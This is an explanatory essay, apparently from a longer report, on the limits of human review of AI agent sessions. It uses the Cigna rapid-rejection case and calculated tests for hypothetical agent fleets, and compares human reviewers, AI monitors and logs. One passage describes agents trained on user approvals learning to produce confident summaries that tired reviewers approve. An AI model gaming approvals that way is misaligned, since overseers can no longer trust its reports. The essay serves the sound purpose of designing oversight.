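In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who oversees it, and that official may then take the blame for its errors. He proposes requiring agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

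Neither work sets a number, but Ben Green's demand for evidence means that a company would have to measure how well its reviewers do.

### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

One documented case of people approving a computer's results too quickly to consider them comes from the US health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor to reject.

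Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through five words in 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 rejections took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine claims, and that the reviews came after patients had received care and so did not deny anyone treatment. This reply is about how much harm a wrong rejection could do, not whether a doctor had considered the claim.

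A short review can still be effective. The breast-screening experts in England spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman's X-rays, and researchers could compare their decisions with later diagnoses to check that the experts were still finding cancers. A company whose reviewers work very quickly needs similar evidence that they are still catching problems.

### When oversight saturates

Reid and colleagues include "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. Oversight is saturated when reviewers have no time left, so any further activity either goes unwatched or takes time from something else. One reviewer reaches that point at 20 recorded hours a week, half of what a single agent produces in a 40-hour week. Fleet C's 50 reviewers reach it at 1,000 hours a week, about what six agents produce running nonstop.

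Reviewers who choose a sample can still spend 75 minutes on each session they watch. If the company requires a person to sign off on every session, fleet A's reviewer would have 3.75 minutes for each, fleet B's reviewers 13 seconds, and fleet C's 0.9 seconds, which is less than Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. Fleet C's company could still truthfully report that a person had approved all five million sessions.

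*Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*, a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks, contrasts a reviewer who checks 10 outputs a day with one who faces 100,000 and approves whatever arrives. The standard reviewer spends about 5.6 hours a day on recordings, which allows 34 minutes for each of 10 outputs or 0.2 seconds for each of 100,000. Review becomes worthless somewhere between those two speeds, at a point that depends on the work. A company could look for that point by planting known errors and measuring how many of them reviewers catch at several speeds.

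### Five tests a company can calculate

The five tests below are new calculations that express the conditions as numbers. No law or regulator prescribes them. The pass marks are assumptions, and a company with more dangerous agents should set stricter ones.

| Test | What the company measures or calculates | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Reviewing time divided by the number of sessions it claims people have reviewed | 75 minutes per one-hour session |
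| Catch | Chance of catching at least one bad session in 13 weeks, if 0.1% of sessions are bad | 90% |
| Delay | Share of watched sessions whose review starts within 24 hours of the session's end | 90% |
| Stop | Time from a reviewer's decision until the affected agents stop, measured in drills | 5 minutes |
| Detection | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection probability, after 13 weeks of planted events | 0.5 |

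Applying the tests to the fleets requires three more assumptions. Reviewers work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and fleet A's agents run during the same hours. The reviewers always start with recent recordings. Each reviewer also gets one planted event a week, and together they catch about 60 percent of these events.

| Test | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, if the company claims to review every session | 3.75 minutes (fail) | 13 seconds (fail) | 0.9 seconds (fail) |
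| Time, if it claims only the sessions people watch | 75 minutes (pass) | 75 minutes (pass) | 75 minutes (pass) |
| Catch | 14% (fail) | 54% (fail) | Over 99.9% (pass) |
| Delay | Nearly all (pass) | At most 76% (fail) | At most 76% (fail) |
| Stop | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| Detection | 0.36 (fail) | 0.48 (fail) | 0.56 (pass) |

The claim that people review every session is the first to fail as a fleet grows, and it is already false with one reviewer and one full-time agent. The delay test fails next, once agents run at weekends and reviewers don't work then. A session that ends between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Sunday waits more than 24 hours for review, and that 40-hour window is 24 percent of the week. Moving some reviewers to weekend shifts would fix this without adding reviewing hours.

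The catch and detection tests are hardest for small companies, whose reviewers watch few sessions. Passing the catch test takes about 3,800 watched sessions, or 15 reviewers for 13 weeks. Fleet A's single reviewer would need almost four years. Fleet B narrowly fails the detection test because its five reviewers would catch 39 of 65 planted events, too few to rule out a detection probability below 0.5. Fleet B would probably pass with two planted events per reviewer each week, but watching them would take a tenth of the reviewers' viewing time.

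A company that can't pass the catch test could make a weaker claim. It could claim the same 90 percent chance of catching, within 13 weeks, a problem that affects 1.5 percent of sessions in fleet A, 0.3 percent in fleet B or 0.03 percent in fleet C. A customer could then judge whether that is good enough. In fleet B, a problem causing just under 100 bad sessions a week could still go unnoticed for more than three months.

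Fleet C passes both statistical tests, although its reviewers watch only one session in 5,040. If 0.1 percent of sessions are bad, about 65,500 bad sessions take place in 13 weeks and its reviewers catch about eight. Those eight may be enough to reveal a widespread fault. Watching recordings is therefore still a meaningful way to discover common problems, but it does not meaningfully protect a particular customer whose session goes wrong.

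### Whether reviewers can stop the agents

The fleet definitions don't establish whether the person watching has the authority to stop an agent, because that depends on each company's rules. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, a way to escalate the problem, and a record of what happened.

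Many organisations would probably struggle to give a stopping time. *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* previews a poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, in which 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident and 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour. At GPT-6 Astra's pace on the OSWorld tasks, fleet A's agents would carry out about 7,700 actions in an hour, fleet B's 154,000 and fleet C's 23 million.

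Reviewers also need to be able to stop all the affected agents without stopping the rest. If all of fleet B's agents follow the same faulty instruction, stopping one leaves 199 running. But if fleet C's reviewers could only stop all 30,000 agents at once, they might hesitate to act on one odd session. A drill could show whether reviewers can stop just the affected group.

### Supporting the reviewer's attention

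Mitchell and colleagues' main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the irony of automation, an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. She argued that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to treat the reviewer's ability to concentrate as part of the system's design.

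They worry that poor oversight can also make agents worse if developers train them on users' approvals. If users notice 60 of every 100 bad sessions they watch and approve the other 40, those 40 will count as successes in training. The agents could then learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people approve.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. They also suggest separating reviewers from people who benefit when the work is approved, and giving anyone who misses planted errors a break, a different task or more training. Companies could look for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure.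 A reviewer who knows that the company tracks viewing time could leave a recording playing and do something else.

Some of these measures take time away from watching. The strict schedule, with more breaks and rotation, leaves 20 reviewing hours a week instead of 25. A reviewer on that schedule must notice 75 percent of reportable events instead of 60 percent to catch as many. The gain from regular breaks can more than make up for the lost time if attention falls quickly, as in the steep detection curve, but is much too small if attention follows the nearly flat one.

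Reviewers can't catch problems in sessions nobody watches, however careful they are, so better attention helps most when a company sends them only a few important cases. Mitchell and colleagues also propose sending people fewer cases, by limiting what agents may do without approval and automating checks that don't require judgement. If agents needed approval in 0.5 percent of sessions, reviewers would have about 45 minutes per request for fleet B and three minutes for fleet C.

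The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Their evidence that oversight skills decline comes partly from self-reports and early studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the limits on coverage would remain even if people adapted completely.

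### Leaving more to AI monitors

Other writers think people should make fewer decisions about individual actions. In *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, Witts (2026) reports that security leaders at a conference took this view. Google Cloud's chief operating officer said there that keeping a person in the loop is "just too slow" against an attack by AI agents. According to Witts, a breach can now take as little as 30 seconds. Reviewing recordings could not stop such an attack. But this argument is about defending computer networks, and a company reviewing how its agents fill out forms often has more time.

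ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues more broadly that a strategy has already failed if it relies on a person spotting a tiny deviation in an agent's 10,000-line log, and that people should instead audit the rules and safeguards that constrain agents. The time this takes doesn't grow with the number of sessions. If a company had 100 safeguards and spent two hours testing each one every 13 weeks, the testing would take up 62 percent of the reviewing time in fleet A, 12 percent in fleet B and about 1 percent in fleet C.

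A safeguard can work as designed and still not cover a particular kind of event. Reviewers who look only at the rules would probably not notice the omission, so some of them still need to watch sessions.

When an AI monitor only flags sessions, people still make the final decision. Letting the monitor stop sessions by itself is riskier. If fleet B's monitor had a false-positive rate of 5 percent and stopped every session it flagged, it would interrupt about ten harmless sessions an hour and still miss seven bad ones a week. Fleet C's monitor would interrupt about 1,500 harmless ones an hour. Automatic stopping would therefore make the most sense for actions that are both dangerous and rare in ordinary work, such as deleting a database.

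Several writers on this side still want people involved. Thoughtworks calls human oversight essential but says it can't be the only control. An article on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, recommends monitors that watch agents as they work and pass serious cases to people. It also recommends random samples outside the normal review queue, so that reviewers can't predict which outputs will be checked. It calls for audits that look for agents reaching the right answer for the wrong reason, and it favours rules that make stopping an agent the expected response when something looks slightly wrong. These proposals overlap with those of Mitchell and colleagues, and the remaining disagreement is largely about how many decisions should reach a person.

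### Keeping recordings for accountability

Recordings can be useful even if almost nobody watches them, because they let a company find out later what happened and who was responsible. The AI Act's rule on keeping logs supports this use. The Mondaq article accepts that logs help with investigations but objects to treating them as oversight: "The logs exist. The oversight does not." It adds that people who approve an agent's work without enough time, context or expertise don't make the process accountable.

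By these numbers, recordings are practical for investigations, at least in smaller fleets. If the company knows which session to open, reviewing it takes 75 minutes however many others the fleet runs. If customers reported half of fleet B's bad sessions, reviewers would examine 17 bad sessions a week in 21 hours, compared with one every ten weeks if they watched 100 random sessions a week. At the same rate, fleet C's customers would report about 2,520 a week, and investigating them all would take 126 reviewers. With only 50, the company would have to group similar complaints or leave some uninvestigated.

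Complaints can also arrive after the recording has been deleted. Copilot Studio keeps recordings for seven days by default. If customers take 30 days on average to complain, and those who haven't yet complained are equally likely to do so on any given day, only about 21 percent of complaints would arrive within those seven days. Nearly all would arrive within six months.

Someone also has to notice the harm before anyone investigates it. A customer who pays the wrong amount may spot the error on their bank statement, but one whose records an agent copied may never find out. The company could keep the recording of the agent copying them for years without anyone having a reason to open it.
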